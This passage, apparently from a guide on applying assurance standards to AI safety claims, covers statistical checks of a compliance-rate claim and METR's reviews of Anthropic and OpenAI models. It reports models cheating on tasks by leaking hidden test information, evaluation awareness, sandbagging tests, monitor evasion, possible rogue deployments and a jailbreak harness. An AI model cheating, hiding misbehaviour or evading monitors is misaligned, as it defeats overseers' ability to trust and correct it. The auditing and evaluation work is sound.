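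The practitioner then recounts the results from the raw log with their own script. They check that there are 10,000 records, that each request appears once and comes from the bank, and that every record has the right dates and checkpoint. Suppose that 30 records contain no answer because a server failed, and the scoring program marked them as refusals. Excluding them barely changes the rate, since 40 of 9,970 is still 0.4%, but the developer got only 9,970 answers. If all 30 requests concerned weapons, the practitioner would also want to know whether a filter had stopped them.

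The claim about the rate depends on how the developer drew the sample. If the developer kept its selection script and the random seed (the starting number that fixes a program's random choices), the practitioner can repeat the draw and should get the same 10,000 requests. Otherwise, they can compare the mix of requests in the sample with the mix in the bank. If a tenth of the bank concerns weapons, a random sample would almost always contain between 910 and 1,090 such requests, so a sample with only 800 would need an explanation.

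### Re-grading a sample of the answers

Recounting can't reveal that the scoring program misjudged an answer, so someone has to read the answers. The practitioner can re-grade all 40 recorded compliances, since mistakes there would make the published figure too high. Mistakes among the 9,960 recorded refusals are a greater worry and would make it too low. Re-grading all the refusals at two minutes each would take one person more than 300 hours, so the practitioner grades a random sample under the written rule without seeing the original grades.

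Suppose they re-grade 300 refusals and find no errors. If a share *p* of all the recorded refusals were wrong, the chance that *n* random draws would include none of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

With *n* = 300, *p* is about 0.99%, or 99 of the 9,960 recorded refusals. The log could therefore contain 139 compliances, or 1.39%, even though the practitioner found no errors in the sample. To keep the total at or under 100, the practitioner has to rule out more than 60 hidden compliances, or 0.602% of the recorded refusals. Solving the formula for *n* gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00602), or about 496.

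| Refusals re-graded, no errors found | Most hidden compliances (95% confidence) | Most compliances in the log | Highest logged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99 | 139 | 1.39% |
| 496 | 60 | 100 | 1.00% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 70 | 0.70% |
| 1,491 | 20 | 60 | 0.60% |

The last row matters because the practitioner set materiality at 20 compliances. A clean sample of 496 supports the statement that the logged rate does not exceed 1%, but it does not show that the figure of 40 is materially correct, because the true count could still be 90 or 100. Showing that the figure is materially correct takes about three times as many re-grades. The formula slightly overstates the number needed because it assumes the practitioner could draw the same answer twice. Correcting for this reduces 1,491 to about 1,385.

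All these figures assume that the re-graders are right. If they caught only four out of five mistakes, 300 clean re-grades would leave room for about 124 hidden compliances instead of 99. The practitioner can measure how many mistakes they catch by mixing in answers that experts have already agreed are compliance. Having two people grade each answer separately also helps catch mistakes.

The bound covers only the runs in the log. The developer also claims that the model complies with fewer than 1% of the requests in its bank of 200,000. That claim needs a further allowance for sampling, because another 10,000 requests would have given a different count. Even with perfect grading, 100 compliances in the log would be consistent with a rate of about 1.2% across the bank. One simple method splits the 5% risk of error equally between sampling and grading. The log may then contain at most 80 compliances,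 which leaves room for 40 hidden ones. Ruling out more than 40 takes about 917 clean re-grades, using 0.025 in place of 0.05 in the formula.

### Rerunning part of the test

Re-grading relies on the answers in the log being the ones that checkpoint 7 gave under the stated settings. The practitioner can test this by sending some of the requests again, but should not expect identical answers.

A rerun of 500 requests is weak evidence about the rate. If the rate is 0.4%, the practitioner should see about two compliances, and would see seven or more in fewer than one in 200 reruns. But if the rate is really 1.39%, the practitioner would see seven or more in only a little over half of reruns. A rerun is better at exposing a wrong checkpoint or setting, and for this the practitioner can repeat each of the 40 requests with which the model complied, say ten times. If the model now refuses all 400,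 the developer probably tested a different checkpoint or used different settings.

If the developer has deleted checkpoint 7, the practitioner can't do any of this and has to look for other evidence that the log is genuine.

### Following up differences

When the practitioner's grade differs from the developer's, the practitioner first needs to find out why. The scoring program may have made a mistake, or the scoring rule may allow both readings. In the second case the problem is in the criteria, and the developer has to clarify the rule and apply it to every answer it affects. A difference between a logged answer and its rerun may be due to chance.

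Suppose the practitioner re-grades 496 refusals and finds one that should count as compliance. Correcting the count of compliant answers to 41 isn't enough, because one error in 496 suggests about 20 in the whole file, and there could be as many as 95. The practitioner reads the misgraded answer and finds that its instructions begin after the 500th character, where the scoring program stopped reading. They then search the log for every recorded refusal longer than 500 characters, find 600, and read them all. Fourteen are compliance, which brings the count to 54.

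That leaves 9,360 recorded refusals. The practitioner should draw a new sample from these, because they chose which answers to set apart after seeing the error. To keep the total at or under 100, they need about 610 re-grades that find no errors.

The remaining work depends heavily on whether the developer corrects its figure. The error of 14 is below the materiality threshold of 20 but above the planning figure of 12. If the developer publishes 54 instead of 40, the practitioner can again allow for up to 20 undetected errors, which takes about 1,400 re-grades that find no errors. If the developer insists on 40, six more errors would make the figure materially wrong, and the practitioner would have to read more than a third of the remaining answers to rule them out. A practitioner who can't obtain that evidence has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw.

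### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Three of METR's reviews followed similar steps on much harder claims. These were Anthropic's judgements of risk, which cannot be checked by recounting a log. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. It defined sabotage as actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed that conclusion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, assessed the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research.

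METR saw much more than the public did. For the October 2025 review, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review by an Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's safety arguments, sample data from the model's alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that the model had not reached a danger threshold. It also received answers to its checklist, which it may not publish. For the March 2026 review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, some of them over several rounds of messages. For the review published in May, METR received the questions from a staff survey that the claim relied on.

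After reading the completed checklist, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen it, to check some of the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could also approach other staff privately. By the time the review was published, METR had interviewed one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak confirmation of a long checklist, and the first people to volunteer may not be the ones with doubts.

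METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power went into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although Anthropic explained its method and later supplied more detail. The estimates affected how far people could rely on the earlier models' record for reassurance about the new one. METR also considered testing Anthropic's automatic monitors on a collection of transcripts of misbehaviour that METR had, but dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers because the transcripts did not match what the monitors were meant to detect.

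METR also drew on its own tests. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the earlier Opus 4.5. METR cautioned that its infrastructure and its checks for cheating differed between the two models' tests. METR does not report re-grading Anthropic's transcripts or rerunning Anthropic's tests in any of the three reviews, so most of the evidence came from documents and answers to questions.

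### Agreement with the conclusion, dispute over the evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion every time, but it rated each step of the argument separately and was less satisfied with some of the evidence. In October, it agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks. It mostly agreed that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR doubted that Anthropic could infer much about simple plans from the difficulty of hiding complex ones. A model might learn in training to keep quiet about a bad motive or to recognise a test without writing down any reasoning about it.

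Anthropic replied on its website that it largely agreed with its internal reviewers and METR, though not with every concern. It published without waiting for consensus and thought more time might have settled some of the disagreements.

Evaluation awareness became METR's main objection in March. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests. METR marked its agreement with this claim as "Uncertain" because it expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. Its other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR added that it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

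In May, METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish its conclusion. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance under 50%, so the survey would have produced the same reassuring result if all 16 had thought the chance was 40%. Employees could see from the title and introduction that the survey's purpose was to rule a danger level in or out, and METR thought this might have made them somewhat more likely to rule it out. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own evaluations and the absence of reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

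An assurance practitioner in the same position could also reach a favourable conclusion on the risk by relying on evidence the developer had not used. But if the developer also wanted assurance on its reasoning, the practitioner would reach an unfavourable conclusion on that part.

### What the questions brought to light

The most important discovery concerned training pressure on the chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing about misbehaviour, the model may stop writing about it but continue to misbehave, which falsely reassures anyone reading the text. Anthropic initially indicated in its checklist answers that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure "may not have been negligible", and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but METR would not have learned that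 it was wrong if it had accepted the signed checklist.

Questions also uncovered faults in individual tests. In the March review, METR learned of methodological problems in Anthropic's runs of SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6's true score was probably lower than Anthropic reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments. An assurance practitioner should respond in the same way to an error whose correction favours the developer, because whatever caused it may have affected other figures.

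METR also learned that an automatic scan had failed on 4% of the training environments, the simulated tasks in which Anthropic trains its models. The scan looked for tasks that reward the model for seeking power. Anthropic had done a basic manual check of that 4%, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty.

The staff survey needed a simpler correction. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic contacted them individually to clarify. It told METR in correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question afterwards. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that 15 participants put the chance under 50% and one did not answer. A practitioner with the 16 original forms and the follow-up messages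 could have found the error by recounting, but METR received only summaries of the follow-ups.

Anthropic changed its reports in response to METR's comments. METR's last draft in October listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier draft. METR (2026) had objected that the February version of the Opus 4.6 report focused mainly on reinforcement learning as a source of dangerous goals, although earlier stages of training could also produce them. This was one of two significant issues that METR removed after seeing the March version.

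### How the reviews compare with an assurance engagement

In the October review, METR criticised evidence and arguments that the developer had set out. When METR announced the review, it distinguished such work from a holistic assessment, in which outsiders build their own case for risk or safety. METR does this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies. METR's description of the October review fits attestation, but the review lacked several parts of an assurance engagement, and METR did not perform any of these reviews under ISAE 3000.

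| Element of an attestation engagement | In METR's reviews |
|---|---|
| Separate practitioner, responsible party and users | Present: METR, Anthropic and the public |
| Someone else made the measurement | Present: Anthropic tested the models and rated the risk |
| Written claims | Present, in Anthropic's reports |
| Suitable criteria | Missing: "very low" had no defined limit |
| Evidence gathered by the practitioner | Partly present: documents, questions, one interview and METR's own tests |
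| Stated level of assurance | Missing |
| Written conclusion with reasons | Present, with disagreements rated by severity |

The missing criteria are the hardest gap to fill. Anthropic wrote that it did not understand the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability. METR noted that Anthropic also had not said how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave to suggest that it had dangerous goals.

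Without a level of assurance, readers also can't tell how much confidence to place in a word like "agree". METR agreed with the bottom line in October after a single interview and in May after finding Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and it used the same rating in both tables. Under the Financial Reporting Council's edition of ISAE 3000, practitioners may not claim to follow the standard unless they have complied with its requirements. METR could not have made that claim without first defining the criteria and the level of assurance.

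The evidence on METR's independence is mixed. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic have given it access and free use of their models. In the March and May reviews, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, which would have been hard to hide because METR was free to tell the public that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to let the developer remove sensitive information but not block a review. Until that changes, readers can't be sure that an unfavourable review would be published in full.

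METR acknowledged in October that it had to assume Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

### Checking what the claim leaves out

All of these procedures start from the developer's claim, so a practitioner who follows them carefully can confirm every sentence of it and still miss an omitted fact that would have changed a reader's decision. ISAE 3000 counts omissions as misstatements, but the log contains nothing that would reveal them.

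In April 2026, a month after METR completed its March review, Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) a technical error that had exposed chains of thought to the program that scores a model's output during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error affected about 8% of training episodes, and Opus 4.6 was among the models trained with it. METR's March review does not mention the error. METR's October checklist had asked about penalties of this kind, but a truthful answer would not have revealed the error, because it had gone unnoticed for a long time.

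Checking the training records might have caught the error, which affected 8% of episodes. Redwood Research estimates that someone who looked at 100 random samples of the scoring program's input, and knew what to look for, would probably have noticed it. The chance that 100 random samples would include no affected episode is about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error of the same type affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, and 100 samples would almost certainly have missed it. Anthropic did not rely much on the chain of thought in its risk reports, so the later error may not have changed METR's conclusion about sabotage.

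The scope of a review can also leave out a source of risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how Anthropic later corrected its February 2026 risk report. The company wrote that it had not considered the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers as a source of risk, and raised its risk rating for February from very low to low. METR had reviewed only the report's section on automated research, so it had no reason to examine the platforms, but a reader who knew only that METR had reviewed the report might have assumed it had examined them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of a later report, in August, but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it had not done so.

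METR found one omission by asking what the conclusion depended on. Anthropic had listed the conditions under which its assessment of Opus 4.6 would also hold for later models. METR pointed out that the list should include a condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, since another developer's safeguards might be weaker than Anthropic's. Anthropic had included that condition in its 2025 report.

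Before testing anything in the running example, a practitioner can likewise write down how the figure of 40 could be correct and still mislead a bank choosing a model. The developer might have trained the model on requests from the bank, for example, or a filter might have blocked the hardest requests. The developer might have replaced checkpoint 7 after the test, or its monitoring might have found customers who got help with fraud by disguising their requests. It might also have left other runs unreported, which the practitioner can't detect from a log that the developer controls.

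For each possibility, the practitioner looks for evidence outside the claim. They can search the training data for requests from the bank, compare the released checkpoint with the tested one, and read the incident reports since 8 September. They can also ask the people who ran the test what they would want to know before relying on the figure. If the answers reveal something that matters to the bank, the developer should add it to the claim. If the developer refuses, the practitioner must treat the omission as a misstatement, even though the model did comply with 40 of the 10,000 requests.

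## Carrying out a direct engagement on a model

In a direct engagement, the practitioner starts with the criteria and produces a figure, because no published figure exists to check. Suppose an insurer wants to buy the invented developer's model but suspects that the developer trained it on requests from its own bank of 200,000. The insurer hires a firm to measure how often checkpoint 7 complies with harmful requests that the developer has never seen, and the developer agrees to cooperate.

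### Fixing the criteria before the first request

Because the firm both writes the scoring rule and applies it, it could unintentionally bias the result. If it decides whether a vague hint counts as help with a crime only after reading the answers, it will know which decision keeps the rate under 1%. So the firm should finish the protocol, date it, and give copies to the insurer and the developer before it sends the model any requests. The copies can leave out the requests.

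The protocol covers the same points as one for an attestation engagement, plus the rule the firm will use to decide whether the model meets the limit. It also needs rules for mishaps. For example, if the server fails, the firm might resend the request once, and report how many requests never got an answer. A trial run of 50 requests will probably expose gaps in the rules, and the firm should then discard those 50 so they can't affect the count.

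Criteria are much harder to write for other kinds of behaviour. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify. A practitioner measuring a model's willingness to resist its operators would have to invent the criteria and persuade the report's users that they were suitable.

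### What the developer still has to supply

METR's public list of its evaluations shows how much a tester depends on the developer when a model's weights are not public. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen publish their weights, and METR marks its tests of their models as having no company involvement. It lists all of its tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships.

For the running example, the developer would have to supply:

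- access to checkpoint 7, with evidence that this is the version answering the requests;
- an account that its abuse monitoring will not suspend, since 2,000 requests for help with crime would look like an attack;
- guidance on the settings that customers use, and on any separate filter that screens requests or answers;
- staff who can explain unexpected results;
- permission to publish.

The developer's guidance on settings is useful, but the developer has an interest in the result. For example, a standing instruction that reminds the model to refuse illegal requests would lower the rate at which it complies with them, but few customers may use one. The firm should ask what customers actually do and choose the settings itself. It also has to decide whether to leave the filter on, to measure the product that customers buy, or turn it off, to measure the model alone.

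Access to the developer's staff matters because documents are rarely clear on their own. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none, and that auditors mainly need people. Written answers can help too. METR reports in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's replies to an assurance checklist made it more confident that its own measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading.

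The firm should settle permission to publish before it starts work. A workable contract would let the developer correct facts and remove defined secrets within a fixed number of days, but not withhold the count.

### Writing the requests

The firm needs a collection of requests to sample at random, because the rate will describe that collection. Specialists could list several hundred criminal aims, settings and styles of wording, and a program could combine them into 200,000 requests. The firm would draw 2,000 at random and replace any that made no sense before sending them to the model. The insurer would still have to trust the specialists' judgement about what criminals ask for.

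It takes less work to write 200 requests and word each one ten ways, but a model that refuses one wording will usually refuse the other nine, so the ten answers carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of wordings and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same request. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 2,000 answers carry as much information as about 1,050 independent ones.

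Once the firm sends its requests to the developer's servers, the developer also has copies and could train the next model on them. The contract can forbid this, but using a new set of requests for each test is safer. OpenAI likewise advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks, and to check whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

### How many requests to send

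The firm wants a test that a model at the 1% limit would rarely pass. If the model complies with each request independently with probability *p*, the chance of *c* or fewer compliances among *n* requests is the sum, for *k* from 0 to *c*, of

C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests from *n*. The firm sets *p* to 1% and finds the largest *c* for which the sum is no more than 5%. With 1,000 requests, a model at the limit has a 2.9% chance of four or fewer compliances and a 6.6% chance of five or fewer, so the cut-off is four. A result of four or fewer shows that the rate is under 1% with 95% one-sided confidence.

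The firm then has to work out how often a good model would pass. If the true rate is 0.4%, as the developer's own test suggests, the model will comply with four of the 1,000 requests on average, and the count will often be five or more by chance.

| Requests sent | Most compliances allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.4% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
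| 299 | 0 | 30% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 63% | 28% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 94% | 58% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 99% | 73% |

With 1,000 requests, the firm would fail more than a third of the time to confirm that a model with a true rate of 0.4% is within the limit. Such a failure would mean that the test was too small to tell, not that the model exceeds the limit. With 2,000 requests, a model at 0.4% would rarely fail, but a model at 0.6%, which is also within the limit, would fail about four times in ten.

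The firm can't fix a failing result by sending more requests and applying the table again. Suppose it planned 1,000 requests, got six compliances, sent another 1,000, and then passed the model with a total of 12. A model that complies with exactly 1% of requests would have two chances to pass under this approach, which would raise its overall chance of passing to about 5.6%, above the 5% the firm had promised. Designs with a planned second stage can be valid, but they need stricter cut-offs.

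Requiring a model to pass several tests also makes it more likely to fail at least one by chance. If the insurer requires the model to pass separate tests in five languages, each with 2,000 requests, a model at 0.4% in every language would pass all five only about 72% of the time.

### Deciding how hard to push the model

A person who wants help with fraud might ask once and give up, or might spend a week trying pretexts. The firm has to choose how much of this effort to imitate, and the measured rate will rise with the effort. In the running example, it could send 2,000 plain requests once each, and another 1,000 disguised as fiction, research or customer service work.

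Testing cannot establish how far a determined attacker could get. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which models tried to break into simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. When performance is still rising, OpenAI recommends reporting the score as a lower bound under the stated budget.

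The same institute's experts found an attack on GPT-5.5 that got forbidden hacking help on all the malicious requests OpenAI had provided. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that kept the attack working across turns of the conversation. Testing with plain requests alone would not have revealed this weakness. The firm in the running example should therefore record the hours, staff and methods it used to disguise requests, and describe the resulting rate as what that effort achieved.

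### Grading the answers

A set of 2,000 answers is small enough for people to grade in full. At two minutes per answer, grading takes one person about 67 hours, or two people working separately about 133 hours in total. A third person who does not know the running total can settle their disagreements under the written rule.

If the firm uses a scoring program alone, small errors can decide the outcome. Suppose the program catches every real compliance but also flags 0.5% of refusals by mistake. For a model with a true compliance rate of 0.4%, it would flag about 18 answers, eight of them correctly, and the model would pass the test only about 9% of the time. To correct this, someone only has to read the 18 flagged answers.

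Missed compliances are harder to find and worse for the insurer. If the program catches only 80% of them, a model at the 1% limit appears to be at 0.8%, and its chance of passing rises from about 4% to about 19%. If the program catches only half, the chance is about 79%.

The firm can allow for missed compliances by lowering the cut-off. If it knows that its program catches at least 80% of compliances, it can set the limit for flagged answers at 0.8% instead of 1%. The cut-off for 2,000 requests then falls from 12 to 9, and a model with a true rate of 0.4% still passes about 89% of the time. The firm can estimate the catch rate by planting known compliances, as in an attestation engagement, but it needs to plant many, since a program that catches 80 out of 100 could have a true catch rate as low as 72%.

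### Presenting the result

Suppose the model complied with 9 of the plain requests and 30 of the disguised ones. The firm would publish these figures with its report.

| Requests | Sent | Complied | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Under the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2,000 | 9 | 0.45% | 0.2% to 0.9% | Yes |
| Disguised | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% | 2.0% to 4.3% | No |

The firm should not combine the rows. The combined rate of 1.3% would apply only to a mix of two plain requests for every disguised one, a ratio the firm chose for convenience. The firm also should not treat the plain rate as confirming the developer's 0.4%, because the two samples come from different collections. The similarity between those rates does make it less likely that the developer trained the model on its own test.

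Besides the table, users need the protocol, a description of how the firm wrote the requests, and a list of what the developer supplied, refused or asked the firm to remove. The developer should see a draft so that it can correct facts. If it disputes a grade, the firm applies the written rule again and records any change. The firm also keeps all 3,000 answers so that another firm can recount them, and stores them securely because some will contain real help with crimes.

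### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how a direct measurement can go wrong even when a skilled evaluator has good access. METR set out to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model is expected to complete half the time. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably without the usual safeguards), access to the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up the Codex harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

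The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would score it. In another it extracted concealed source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR believes the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect the rate.

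The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

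OpenAI had to approve METR's post, as it did other outside testers' publications. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of this review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

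### What a practitioner could conclude from such a measurement

Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving such runs out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, which is doubtful when the missing ones are among the longest. The test can't show which assumption is right, because the model never made an honest attempt in those runs.

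A practitioner who had committed to METR's standard method in the protocol could still report 11.3 hours and conclude that the figure follows the stated rules. That would be accurate but of little use to a customer who wants to know what the model can do. If the practitioner discovers after starting work that the criteria are unsuitable, ISAE 3000 requires them to consider whether to continue and how to explain the problem in the report.

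The practitioner could still report that the horizon is probably at least 5 hours, provided that few cheating attempts went undetected. The confidence interval starts at 5 hours even when cheating counts as failure, and the other treatments give higher estimates. But the practitioner could not report an upper limit. For example, they could not conclude that the model can't do a week of skilled work, because 40 hours is at the edge of one interval and well inside another.

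The practitioner could also measure and report how often the model cheated on a fixed set of tasks under a fixed prompt. For a company about to let the model work unsupervised on its software, that rate might matter more than the time horizon.

METR did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. METR based this conclusion mainly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, rather than on its own measurement. In an assurance report, the practitioner would have to make that clear and show how it had checked OpenAI's scores, because otherwise readers would assume that the independent test supported the conclusion.

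### METR's risk assessments of four companies and then one

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was much broader than a test of one model and involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models internally. METR studied what the models could do, how well their aims matched their developers' intentions, and how closely the companies monitored them.

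METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. This resembles a direct engagement because METR gathered evidence and reached its own judgement instead of checking a company's statement. But "plausibly", like "very low" in Anthropic's risk reports, has no defined threshold, so a practitioner could give assurance only on parts of the judgement, such as how often agents evaded a particular monitor in a specified test.

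METR lists a further exercise that ran from August to October 2026. Those dates match its assessment of Anthropic, the only company in the resulting report. Four researchers spent 11 weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI.

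The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the main measurement. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one, and compared its growth before and after October 2025. Growth since then was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged the overall factor to be about two, though it thought anything from 1.3 to 3 was possible. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty.

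The structure resembles that of a New York bias audit, where the auditor calculates a ratio from records the client supplies. METR chose the question and did the analysis, but depended on Anthropic for the scores of unreleased models. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 in documentation for a model called Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

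METR gave little weight to informal polls on Slack in which staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. METR also pointed out weaknesses in its own measure. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate real progress, and growth in the comparison period might have been unusually slow.

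METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The agreement let METR disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help others to go faster.

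*The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Readers of a company's audit report don't see the auditor's evidence either, but they know which standards the auditor followed, and in many countries a regulator inspects the auditor's files. METR's readers have neither protection, so redaction is a bigger problem for them.

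Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff will have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors and can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may still redact customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture, though this last category could be narrow or wide depending on who interprets it.

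As part of the same exercise, METR also did work closer to attestation by reviewing a section of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The extra access was relevant to both kinds of work, because the data METR used for its own estimate could also inform its view of Anthropic's claims.

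### When the model recognises the test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves better when it notices a test, the practitioner will measure that better behaviour accurately but report a rate that doesn't match what customers experience. Larger samples and better graders can't correct for this.

Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when told that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model scored 100% on two versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a third task. But its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, versus 0% of comparison samples. OpenAI reports these figures in its playbook and acknowledges that the model's suspicion is a reason not to read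 too much into the reassuring result.

The 52% figure comes from scenarios Apollo built to tempt the model, so it can't be applied to plain requests for help with fraud. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, but gave no rate.

Models may also respond to the identity of the person asking. In August 2026, Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour when researchers varied the user's identity but kept the task the same. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the effects were small on average, but that models gave employees of AI companies more cautious answers. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. A practitioner who finds no mention of testing in a new model's reasoning therefore can't conclude that the model was unaware of being tested.

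In the running example, the model's awareness of being tested could hide a breach of the limit. Suppose the model recognises a share *a* of the test requests and refuses all of those, but treats the rest as it would a real customer's. The rate in real use is then the measured rate divided by (1 − *a*). If the model recognises half the requests, a measured rate of 0.45% corresponds to 0.9% in use. If it recognises 60%, the rate in use is above the 1% limit. This is a worst case, since models refuse most harmful requests whether or not they suspect a test, but the firm can't rule it out by sending another 2,000 requests.

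The firm can make the model less likely to recognise a test by writing requests with the length, spelling and clumsiness of real ones and sending them from accounts that look like ordinary customers'. It might learn what real requests look like from anonymised examples in the developer's monitoring records. If it has access to the chain of thought, it can compare how often the model complies when its reasoning mentions a test and when it doesn't. But crude requests are easier both to recognise as tests and to refuse, so a difference would not prove that awareness of the test caused the refusals.

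Chiodo thinks that test environments can't be trusted alone and that auditors have to sample the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling real interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. For the insurer's question, real conversations would show whether checkpoint 7 behaves with customers as it does in the test, but they would contain few of the disguised requests that the firm thought to try. Only the developer can supply these conversations.

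## Judging evidence that the developer produced

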